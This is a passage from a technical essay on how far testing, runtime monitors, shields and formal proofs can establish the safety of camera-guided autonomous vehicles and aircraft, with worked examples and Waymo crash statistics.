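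A possible shortcut is to test a program, fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage of debugging and on 0.08% five bugs later. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure rates and estimated that the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would appear only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years.

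Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. After 40 failures in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

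Faster testing helps only if the system takes inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that takes one input a day could reach the target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller and the camera in the braking example each take at least ten inputs a second.

Prior knowledge could also shorten the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability of a further t hours without a failure is

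t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 good hours, the observer should therefore give even odds on another 1,000. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours of evidence. To reach that conclusion after a short test, the observer has to believe most of it beforehand. The partial priors described earlier have the same limit, since their bound never falls below the rate the experts chose.

A good development process can't justify that belief either. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

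Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the basic message of their earlier work still held. They said the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, and is not the fixed number that many readers thought they had set. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the value of those tests depends on whether the simulator is accurate and detects failures when they occur. They also regretted that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, which would help to settle how much to trust a proof.

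### How many miles for a car?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, American road traffic had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to cover to support three different claims with 95% confidence:

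| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the 3/p rule. For the second row, precision depends on the number of failures counted, and an estimate within 20% needs about 96. Safer cars must drive further to produce 96 failures, so their safety is harder to measure. The third row is for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

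A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public used them.

However, the number of years needed depends on the size of the fleet. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock had cited neither of the 1993 papers.

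### What 271 million miles support

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Google's project later became Waymo, whose taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of average human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. It publishes the differences, from which the approximate counts follow:

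| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Chance can't explain these differences. Even for the most serious crashes, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine, far below 58. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

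The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed much less often than human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), its study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports Austin as an exception. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, so the result there may depend on which crashes and which months a study counts. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers.

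Waymo's mileage is not quite enough to support a conclusion about deaths alone, which its comparison groups with serious injuries. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had no deaths over that distance, they would need slightly more driving to reach the required 275 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The human rate is a national figure that includes motorways and country roads, so if city streets have fewer deaths per mile, the cars would need to drive even further.

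None of this contradicts the 1993 papers. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, human driving results in one death about every 3.7 million hours, nearly 300 times the target rate for airliners. Butler and Finelli would have put that rate in their "moderate" range. Human drivers crash often enough that operating evidence can show that a car is safer than they are.

### What the miles can't support

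The 3/p rule assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo's system keeps changing. The company reviews each new software release before using it. In July 2026, Waymo was testing its driving system in a new model of car with a specialist on board, and preparing to drive without a specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. If miles driven by earlier releases didn't count, a new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

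Restarting the operating record with each release would be too strict, since a release that changes little should inherit most of its predecessor's record. How much it should inherit is a matter of judgment. Littlewood and Strigini observed that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and that an attempted fix can do any amount of harm. It is at least as hard to tell which of a neural network's behaviours retraining has left unchanged.

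Waymo can reply that its results have held up through many changes. It reported in an earlier update that its safety performance had remained robust while the operating environment "changed substantially". This is evidence that the record carries over to new conditions, but it comes mostly from the frequent, less serious crashes. In Atlanta, for instance, the taxis had driven 8.6 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury or death. Over the same distance, average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes, with a 15% chance of having none.

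Waymo also chooses which roads its taxis use. Its comparison leaves motorways out of the human figures and adjusts for the parts of each city where the taxis drive, but it can't adjust for the time of day. The cities in the comparison have little snow, so the figures don't show how the taxis would perform in a Minnesota winter. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. According to Waymo, a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The figures therefore support only a claim about replacing today's average driving in these places.

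Finally, a crash record is available only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release software, and later checks that decision against the crash record. A company with three prototype robots has no crash record, which is one reason sceptics give runtime safeguards as much weight as operating evidence.

### A monitor and a backup

The standard design, often called a Simplex architecture, has three parts. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, normally drives the robot. A backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a halt. A monitor selects which controller to use at every step. The aim is to prove the robot safe by analysing only the monitor, the backup and the physics.

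Take the braking car again. It is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared and must stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle. Suppose it can accelerate at no more than 3 metres per second squared and the monitor acts ten times a second. The monitor has to allow for the worst thing the network could do before the next check, which is to accelerate as hard as possible:

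1. In a tenth of a second, the car moves 2.0 metres closer and reaches 20.3 metres per second.
2. Full braking from that speed takes 20.3² / (2 × 8) = 25.8 metres.
3. Adding the 5-metre margin gives 2.0 + 25.8 + 5 = 32.8 metres.

At this speed, the monitor therefore switches to full braking when the obstacle is 32.8 metres away or closer. The proof that this works assumes that the car starts in a state from which the backup can stop it in time. The monitor lets the network act only if, whatever the network does, the backup will still be able to stop the car in time from the next state. Otherwise the backup brakes now, while there is still room. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it holds for a network with billions of parameters and after retraining.

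Johnson and Butler state in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design a system to make it so. A simple backup also lets engineers argue that it has no design faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence for this kind of claim from evidence that a system fails rarely, and suggest that the first kind is useful when a system has two dissimilar channels. Suppose the network makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 trips, and engineers are 99% sure that the monitor and backup are free of faults. Even if a faulty backup would fail on exactly the trips where the network does, the overall risk is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. Testing could establish the first number with 30,000 failure-free trips, whereas testing the whole system to one in a million would take 3 million. Engineers would still have to justify the 99%, and the multiplication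 is valid only if faults in the backup are no more likely when the network is worse than expected.

A cautious monitor will sometimes brake unnecessarily, which makes the robot less reliable and can be dangerous if another car is close behind. The design also needs a safe backup. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup has to be able to fly it.

### Shields

Before each step, a shield computes which actions are safe enough and replaces the controller's proposed action if it isn't one of them. In a Markov model, "safe enough" can mean that the action keeps the robot within a set of safe states with at least a chosen probability, γ.

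That rule depends on the robot's true state, which a camera doesn't measure directly. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) extends shields to this case. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the controller receives observations instead of the state, and each observation has a known probability in each state. In an interval POMDP, each of these probabilities is given as a range. Here the observations are the network's outputs, and the ranges are confidence intervals from labelled test data, widened by a union bound.

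The shield keeps track of a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. Since the error rates are ranges, it has to keep a set of beliefs. One step works like this, using the numbers from an example by Scarbro and Mangal but applied to a road that is either clear or blocked:

1. Before looking, the shield puts the probability that the road is clear between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The network reports "clear". It does this with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the road is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is blocked.
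3. By Bayes's rule, the lowest new probability that the road is clear is 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54. The highest is 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.87.
4. Driving on is safe only if the road is clear, so its worst-case probability of being safe is 0.54. The shield allows it if the threshold, β, is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6.

With many states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store. The shield therefore keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability and updates them at each step by linear programming. The resulting set is larger than the exact one, so the shield may block a safe action, but it won't allow an action that fails the test under some belief in the exact set.

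The guarantee has the nested form described earlier. With the chosen confidence in the data, the robot stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. In the experiments γ was 1, so a threshold of β = 0.95 guarantees only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of staying safe for 20 steps. Raising that to 99% would require a threshold of 0.9995, at which a shield with noisy perception would probably block almost every action.

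### How well the shield worked

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields in four simulated tasks, using the same trained controller and 200 runs for each setting. A run could end in failure, finish safely or get stuck because the shield had blocked every action. The table shows two of the tasks, with each shield at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures. The single-belief shield ignores the ranges and treats the measured error rates as exact. The sampling shield checks a sample of the possible beliefs, which takes less computation but gives no guarantee.

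| Task and shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, interval shield | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| TaxiNet, sampling shield | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| TaxiNet, single-belief shield | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Obstacle grid, interval shield | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Obstacle grid, sampling shield | 8% | 86% | 6% |
| Obstacle grid, single-belief shield | 16% | 52% | 32% |

Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates clearly reduced failures compared with ignoring it. The percentages are probably slightly too favorable, because the researchers picked the best of nine thresholds for each shield using the same runs that produced them. An aircraft that leaves its permitted range in a quarter of 20-step runs is also far from safe. TaxiNet's perception is poor, and no shield can recover information that the network has lost. The obstacle task provides even less information, since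 50 states produce only three different observations. In that task, the interval shield prevented failures mostly by stopping the robot, so it would need a backup for when no action is permitted.

An older type of shield considers which states are possible but not how likely they are. It blocked almost every TaxiNet run from the start, because the network was too unreliable for the shield to rule out many states. In a separate TaxiNet comparison, a shield based on conformal prediction failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

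The interval shield was too slow for the other two tasks, pole balancing (82 states) and refuelling (344 states). It was also unnecessary for pole balancing, where the network's output almost identified the state and 97–99% of runs finished safely with every shield that the researchers could run.

Unlike the conformal bounds for trajectories described earlier, the interval shield uses the network's error rates in each state separately, so the rates remain valid if a new controller visits the states in different proportions. But the simulations always drew the network's errors from within the measured ranges. If fog pushes the real error rates outside those ranges, the guarantee no longer applies.

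### The modellers' reply

Advocates of models accept that safeguards are useful but deny that they make models unnecessary. The proof for the braking car assumes that the monitor knows the distance to the obstacle. If the monitor gets that distance from the same network that drives the car, it misses any obstacle the network misses, and the backup never brakes. If the measured distance can be too long by up to 2 metres, the monitor has to switch to the backup at 34.8 metres, and the 2-metre figure has to be justified by either a worst-case bound on the sensor's error or a measured distribution of its errors.

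A separate sensor helps less than its error rate suggests if the same conditions cause both sensors to fail. Suppose the network misses an obstacle throughout one approach in 1,000, and a radar monitor misses it in one approach in 100. If the failures were independent, both would miss it in one approach in 100,000. Now suppose that bad weather affects 1% of approaches and causes all of the network's misses and half of the radar's. In bad weather, the network then misses 10% of obstacles and the radar 50%. If their misses are otherwise independent, both miss the obstacle in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 of all approaches, or one in 2,000. This is 50 times the first estimate, although neither sensor's overall error rate has changed.

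The 1993 papers support the modellers on this point. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions failed independently, partly because an input that causes one version to fail is probably hard for the others too. Butler and Finelli add that no practical experiment can confirm independence at very low failure rates. A sceptic who relies on a monitor and a backup therefore needs a model of when they fail together.

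Models can also help design the monitor. *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, 2024) calculates the condition that the network's outputs must satisfy for the whole system to be safe, and checks the outputs against it during operation. The TaxiNet guard and the interval shield also depend on data about when the network makes errors.

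Sceptics can still answer that the safeguard's model is much smaller than a model of the whole robot. For the braking car, it covers one distance measurement and one braking manoeuvre. The safeguard's model also gets tested far more often in operation than the robot as a whole does. Every approach to an obstacle produces a distance measurement that engineers can later check against the recordings, while a serious crash may happen once in many millions of miles.

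## Can a proof cover what a camera sees?

A worst-case proof needs a defined set of allowed inputs, and nobody can specify the set of all images that a camera could capture of a runway or a street. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that even a requirement to recognise every image of a car five metres ahead has no precise meaning, because the image depends on much more than the distance.

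Researchers have tried four ways around this problem. They replace the camera with a network that generates images, model it with geometry, state how accurate perception has to be, or compute that requirement automatically from the rest of the robot.

### A network that generates the images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera of a taxiing aircraft with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network generates images while a second is trained to distinguish them from a set of example images, which in this case came from a flight simulator. The trained generator produces an image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers called latent variables, which represent everything else that changes the picture.

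The generator and the perception network together form a single network with only four inputs, so a verifier can compute the aircraft's reachable set as it would for any robot whose controller takes a few numbers as input. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering commands over every image the generator can produce there. They used these bounds to compute which cells the aircraft could reach, and repeated the calculation until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

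Katz and colleagues kept the problem manageable by shrinking the images to 8 by 16 grey pixels and using a small perception network, TinyTaxiNet, instead of Boeing's 24-layer TaxiNet.

Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis for an aircraft that starts up to 10 metres from the centre line and up to 10 degrees off course. With the original method, the reachable set shrank to 661 cells, or 4% of the total, and stayed there. The modelled aircraft therefore always ends up near the centre line, whatever values the latent variables take. A more precise method that analyses two steps at once reduced the set to 240 cells.

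### Progress on the braking car

Cai and colleagues also analysed a braking car with a camera that produces 32 by 32 grey pixels. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, later analysed the same car and the same image generator by working backwards from the collision as well as forwards from the start. The first three rows of the table are Cai and colleagues' results:

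| Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Two steps at once | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Three steps at once | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Forwards and backwards | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |

The one-step method failed even for a car that is almost stationary 60 metres from the obstacle. Each cell is 0.6 metres wide, and a car travelling at 0.3 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres between images. This small movement extends the computed set into the next cell, and the method then counts that whole cell as reachable. This repeats at every step until the computed set reaches the obstacle.

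We can learn little about the network from the 3,464 cells with a collision. Full braking slows this car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v. For about 32% of the combinations of distance and speed, that is more than the distance left, so most of these cells would contain a collision even with perfect perception.

The complete result is impressive, although it took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues also measured how closely the generator's images match the simulator's. The generator's images scored 0.449 on a standard measure that gives identical images a 1. They matched the scene's average brightness but lost its structure, so the proof covers images that look little like what the simulated camera records.

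They therefore trained a replacement, which scored 0.713 on grey images and 0.823 on colour ones. Its latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting, so the engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. The verifier lets these conditions change freely from one image to the next, which is cautious. With the colour version, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. The analysis was unfinished for nearly all of the remaining 1,825.

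Some changes that make a system easier to verify also make it worse. When Cai and colleagues reduced the controller's rate from 20 commands a second to 5, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, but the number of cells with a collision rose by 4.4%. Akinwande and colleagues compared two perception networks for the colour images. The larger network misjudged distance by 0.17 metres on average and the smaller by 0.38 metres, but in about ten hours of computation the researchers could prove only 10 cells safe with the larger network and 120 with the smaller.

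In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, because a verifier has to allow for a wide range of values that correspond to nothing in the world. Their model produces one image for each state, and they trained it to make the controller respond as it would to the original image. In four simulated tasks, this made the verifier's bounds on how well the system meets its requirement between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Part of that gain comes from proving less, because a model with one image per state covers only one kind of light and one kind of weather.

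A generator can produce images that no camera would take, which leads to false alarms. A more dangerous mistake is failing to produce images that a real camera does take, because the proof then doesn't cover them. This is most likely for rare scenes, such as low sun reflected in a puddle, because the generator's training data contains few or no examples of them.

### Computing the images from geometry

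Geometric models compute an image from the positions of the camera and the objects. Mitra and colleagues describe a landing system in which researchers rewrote a simple camera model as a neural network, so that a verifier could analyse it together with the controller. A different runway needs a new camera model. Other researchers built road scenes from triangles and grouped all camera positions that give identical images. Their largest scenes had up to 800 triangle edges and took about an hour to analyse.

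Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, treat each moving object separately. To see how this works, take one row of pixels that shows a black pole against a white background. Suppose the robot's state puts the right-hand edge of the pole somewhere between 10.2 and 10.6 pixels from the left of the image:

1. If the edge is at e, the pole covers a share e − 10 of the pixel that runs from 10 to 11.
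2. The brightness of that pixel is therefore 11 − e, which lies between 0.4 and 0.8.
3. The pixels to its right are white, and those to its left are black as far as the pole extends.

Each pixel now has a range that depends on the robot's state, and the verifier can carry these ranges through the controller and the dynamics. With several objects, the method finds ranges for each and then combines them, accounting for objects that block others from view. It can therefore handle an arm whose two links turn by different amounts, unlike earlier methods, which transform the whole image.

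Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three standard simulated control tasks with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. It produced reachable sets that were useful for several time steps and then grew looser. Bounding the images for one step took up to 26 seconds.

These ranges are sound for the scene the engineer describes, a guarantee that no trained generator can provide. But the engineer has to describe every object that affects the image, which is easy for a cart and a pole on a plain background and much harder for a street with shadows, wet asphalt and other cars. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real robots would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

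### Perception contracts

A perception contract leaves images out and states which estimates are acceptable in each true state. The robot that steers towards the middle of its lane gives a simple example. If it is x metres to the right of the middle and its network estimates the distance as z, it moves to x − 0.5z. It stays within 2 metres of the middle if

−2 ≤ x − 0.5z ≤ 2, which is the same as 2x − 4 ≤ z ≤ 2x + 4.

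When the robot is in the middle, any estimate between −4 and 4 metres is acceptable. At the right-hand edge, where x = 2, the estimate must lie between 0 and 8. The network can overestimate x by up to 6 metres, but it can't underestimate it by more than 2, because that would place the robot on the left. A single error limit for all positions could therefore be no more than 2 metres, so a contract that varies with position allows many more harmless errors.

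The proof shows that the robot never leaves the lane if every estimate satisfies the contract. It doesn't cover the camera or the network, so somebody still has to show that the network satisfies the contract. Mitra and colleagues explain that a verifier can't do this, because the contract refers to the robot's true position, which isn't part of the network's input. Researchers instead test the network on images for which they know the true position. They can also search the contracts that guarantee safety for the one satisfied by the largest number of recorded estimates.

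If no contract both guarantees safety and fits the data, the engineer can narrow the operating conditions and try again. Researchers used this method on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera to find the ranges of sun angle and ambient light in which the landing is safe. Pilots and operators could use these ranges to decide when to switch the system off.

Checking a contract while the robot is working is harder, because the robot doesn't know its true position. An estimate of 3 metres is acceptable if the robot is at the right-hand edge of the lane but not if it is a metre to the left of the middle. One remedy is to work out which true positions are compatible with the estimate and choose an action that is safe for all of them.

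### The weakest assumption for TaxiNet

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute the requirement on perception automatically. They apply the method to the TaxiNet aircraft, with the same safety limits as in the Markov analysis:

1. Model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states, and let the network report anything at all.
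2. Find every report that would make a failure possible, whatever the network reports afterwards.
3. Forbid those reports and allow all others.

The result is called the weakest assumption because it rules out only network behaviour that could cause the modelled aircraft to fail. Any network that satisfies it keeps the modelled aircraft safe. The calculation uses no images and doesn't depend on the size of the network. With 303 possible reports, it took 82 seconds on a laptop.

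The simplest version has three position bands (left, centre and right) and three headings, so the network has nine possible reports. Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right. It has to turn left immediately, and three of the nine reports make the controller do so: the correct one, one whose only mistake is placing the aircraft in the centre, and one whose only mistake is giving its heading as straight ahead.

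Păsăreanu and colleagues also published the network's error rates for these bands, from the same 11,108 images as the Markov analysis. Combining the two gives the chance that a single report causes a failure, assuming that errors in position and heading are independent:

| True position and heading | What the aircraft must do | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Right, pointing right | turn left | 25.7% |
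| Right, pointing straight | not turn right | 12.1% |
| Centre, pointing right | not turn right | 10.4% |
| Left, pointing left | turn right | 2.9% |
| Left, pointing straight | not turn left | 1.4% |
| Centre, pointing left | not turn left | 0.2% |

In the first state, the network gets both position and heading right only 31% of the time, but its output is good enough 74% of the time. The mirror-image state is about nine times safer. An engineer with limited time should therefore collect more training images of aircraft on the right and pointing right, a more specific recommendation than either analysis supports alone.

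### A monitor that tracks the aircraft without looking

Păsăreanu and colleagues also turn the assumption into a runtime monitor, which stops the aircraft when the network makes a report that the assumption rules out. The monitor checks only the reports, not the aircraft's true position. The researchers use PRISM to confirm that the modelled aircraft never fails with the monitor in place.

A monitor can catch the network's mistakes by looking only at the network's output, because the modelled aircraft starts in a known position and each command moves it in exactly one way. The monitor can therefore work out the true position from the past commands. Its seven states correspond exactly to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. On a real taxiway, wind or a slipping tyre would make the calculated position drift from the true one, and the guarantee would no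 longer hold.

With the published error rates, the monitor would have a 22% chance of stopping the aircraft within four steps and a 49% chance within ten. Without the monitor, the same reports would cause failures equally often. The earlier Markov model gave a probability of less than 3% after four steps, probably mostly because it used narrower bands. With only three bands, a single wrong turn takes the aircraft from the centre to the edge. Dividing the taxiway differently can therefore change the result more than measuring the error rates more precisely.

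### Two ways to analyse one aircraft

The table compares the Markov analysis with the two worst-case treatments of the taxiing aircraft.

| | Markov chain | Weakest assumption | Proof with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs besides models of controller and motion | Labelled images that represent operation | None | An image generator and the perception network itself |
| Question | How likely is a failure within N steps? | Which reports keep the aircraft safe? | Can any generated image lead to a failure? |
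| Meaning of a negative result | Failure is too likely, and the error rates show where to improve | No network could keep the aircraft safe with this controller | A specific failing case, or no answer because the bounds are too loose |
| What would make the result false | Different error rates, or errors that come in runs | Motion that differs from the model | A real image that the generator can't produce |

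Worst-case analysis has a clear advantage over the Markov chain when errors come in runs, because the chain doesn't model runs. Both worst-case treatments allow the worst permitted report at every step, so they already cover a hundred bad images in a row.

The Markov chain is more useful than worst-case analysis when the network is mediocre, as TaxiNet is. Worst-case analysis shows that some of the network's possible outputs would take the aircraft off the taxiway, and testing shows that the network produces them. Worst-case analysis can't add anything further, but the Markov chain can still show whether retraining the network would reduce failures by a tenth or by nine tenths.

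An engineer choosing between two imperfect networks needs a probability of failure, which a contract does not give when a network breaks it. But even a very low probability does not rule out a particular failure, such as turning towards a parked aircraft. An engineer who has to rule one out needs a contract that the network satisfies.

### Perception errors as an opponent

A contract can be hard to find when the robot moves in complicated ways. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis starts from a limit on the perception error and computes which states are safe. It assumes that the error is always the worst one within the limit, given the robot's true state.

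Take the lane robot again, and let Vₖ(x) be the smallest distance to the edge of the lane that the opponent can force over the next k steps. A negative value means that the robot leaves the lane. With no steps left, V₀(x) = 2 − |x|. With more steps, it is the smaller of the present distance and the worst future one:

Vₖ(x) = min(2 − |x|, the lowest value of Vₖ₋₁(0.5x − 0.5e) for any allowed error e).

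If errors can reach 3 metres, a robot in the middle of the lane can end up 1.5 metres away after one step and 2.25 metres away after two, so V₂(0) = −0.25. If errors can't exceed 2 metres, the value never becomes negative. For a real robot, which moves continuously, the same idea leads to a differential equation that a computer solves on a grid of states.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this method to an aircraft that taxis by camera. It sets error limits that cover a chosen share of the errors on test images. If the limits cover up to 99.68% of those errors, an aircraft that starts on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds. At 99.7%, the original controller is no longer safe, but the analysis identifies other settings that are. Each calculation took at most two seconds.

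The 99.68% figure is the probability that the error on a single image stays within the limits, not the probability that the aircraft is safe. If the aircraft takes one image a second and the errors are independent, it has about a 6% chance of at least one error outside the limits in 20 seconds. Such an error might do no harm, because the proof assumes the worst error within the limits at every moment, but the analysis doesn't estimate how often it would cause harm.

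The method gives tighter results than tools that represent reachable sets by simple shapes. For a simulated rover with a neural-network controller, one of those tools computed an unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the method's. For another controller, Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random runs from every point on a grid, but these runs missed many states that the analysis had correctly identified as unsafe. The drawback is the size of the method's grid, which has 100 million points when three state variables and time are each divided into 100 points. Each further variable makes it 100 times larger.

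### The gap between modelled and real images

A proof about modelled images would also cover the real camera if somebody could bound how much the network's estimates differ between modelled and real images. The images wouldn't have to match pixel by pixel, because the controller responds only to the network's output. Suppose that, for every real image, the model can produce an image of the same state for which the network's estimate differs by at most δ. If the verifier widens every estimate by δ in both directions, its proof will cover the real camera too.

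None of the studies above establishes such a bound. Katz and colleagues provide a measure of how much of the range of plausible images their generator covers. Geng and colleagues compared runs using modelled images with runs using the original images, from 20 starting points. The paths differed by less than 1% of the range of each state variable in three tasks and by 4.45% in the braking task, but the original images were also simulated. Akinwande and colleagues also used simulated images and state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces.

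To find δ for a real camera, engineers would have to record images and measure the robot's position accurately and independently for each one. They could then compare the network's estimates for the real and modelled images. If they fix δ in advance and the estimates differ by no more than δ for all of 3,000 independent images, they can say with 95% confidence that the difference would exceed δ for at most about 0.1% of such images. Conformal prediction could set similar bounds for whole runs. The proof would then rule out failure whenever the difference stays within δ, and the test would bound how often it exceeds δ in the places and weather where the engineers recorded the images.

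## Do the computed probabilities contain the true risk?

The three-look robot's collision probability of 0.001 can be badly wrong even if engineers have measured its miss rate perfectly and its surroundings never change (the next section deals with surroundings that do). Suppose 5% of days are foggy and the network misses every obstacle in fog. For the overall miss rate to stay at 0.1, the network has to miss 0.05/0.95 = 5.3% of obstacles on clear days. The probability of a collision is then

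0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 0.050,

which is fifty times the answer for independent misses.

A miss is evidence of fog, so it raises the probability of another miss. Half of all misses happen in fog, so after one miss the chance of another is 53%. After two misses the robot is almost certainly in fog and the chance is 95%, but the original chain uses 10% every time.

That chain has only one state for "missed once". Some robots in that state are in fog and will miss again, while others are in clear air and will probably stop. The engineer can correct the chain by splitting each state into a foggy one and a clear one, with miss rates of 1 and 0.053. But somebody has to think of fog first, and the test images need labels showing which are foggy.

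A cheaper correction is to let the chain remember whether the last look was a miss. It needs no labels for fog, only the frequency with which one miss follows another. The table shows how far this gets:

| Model | Three misses in a row | Ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent looks | 0.001 | 0.0000000001 |
| Remembers the last look | 0.028 | 0.0003 |
| Fog in the state | 0.050 | 0.050 |

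A Markov chain with a memory of one look gives about half of the true risk for three looks and less than a hundredth of it for ten. Each consecutive miss strengthens the evidence of fog, but the chain's memory is too short to accumulate that evidence.

Engineers assume independence when they calculate the benefit of repeated observations. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) treats each surveillance message between two aircraft as an independent chance to detect a conflict. The computed probability of failing to detect the conflict in time falls from 0.319% with a look-ahead of five seconds to 0.089% with six and 0.025% with seven. If a faulty transmitter made every message unusable in 0.1% of encounters, the true probability would be at least 0.1% at any look-ahead.

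### Do misses really come in runs?

We can expect errors to come in runs. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same image. Its errors look random only because the images vary, and images taken a tenth of a second apart vary very little.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The learned component receives 12 camera images of the sign and must have at most a 2 in 10,000 chance of missing it. Suppose detecting the sign in one image were enough. If misses were independent, a network that missed the sign in 49% of images would meet the target, since 0.49¹² is just under 0.0002. If the network always detected the sign in all 12 images or in none, it could miss the sign in at most 0.02% of images. An engineer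 therefore can't turn the target into a requirement for single images without knowing how strongly the misses depend on one another.

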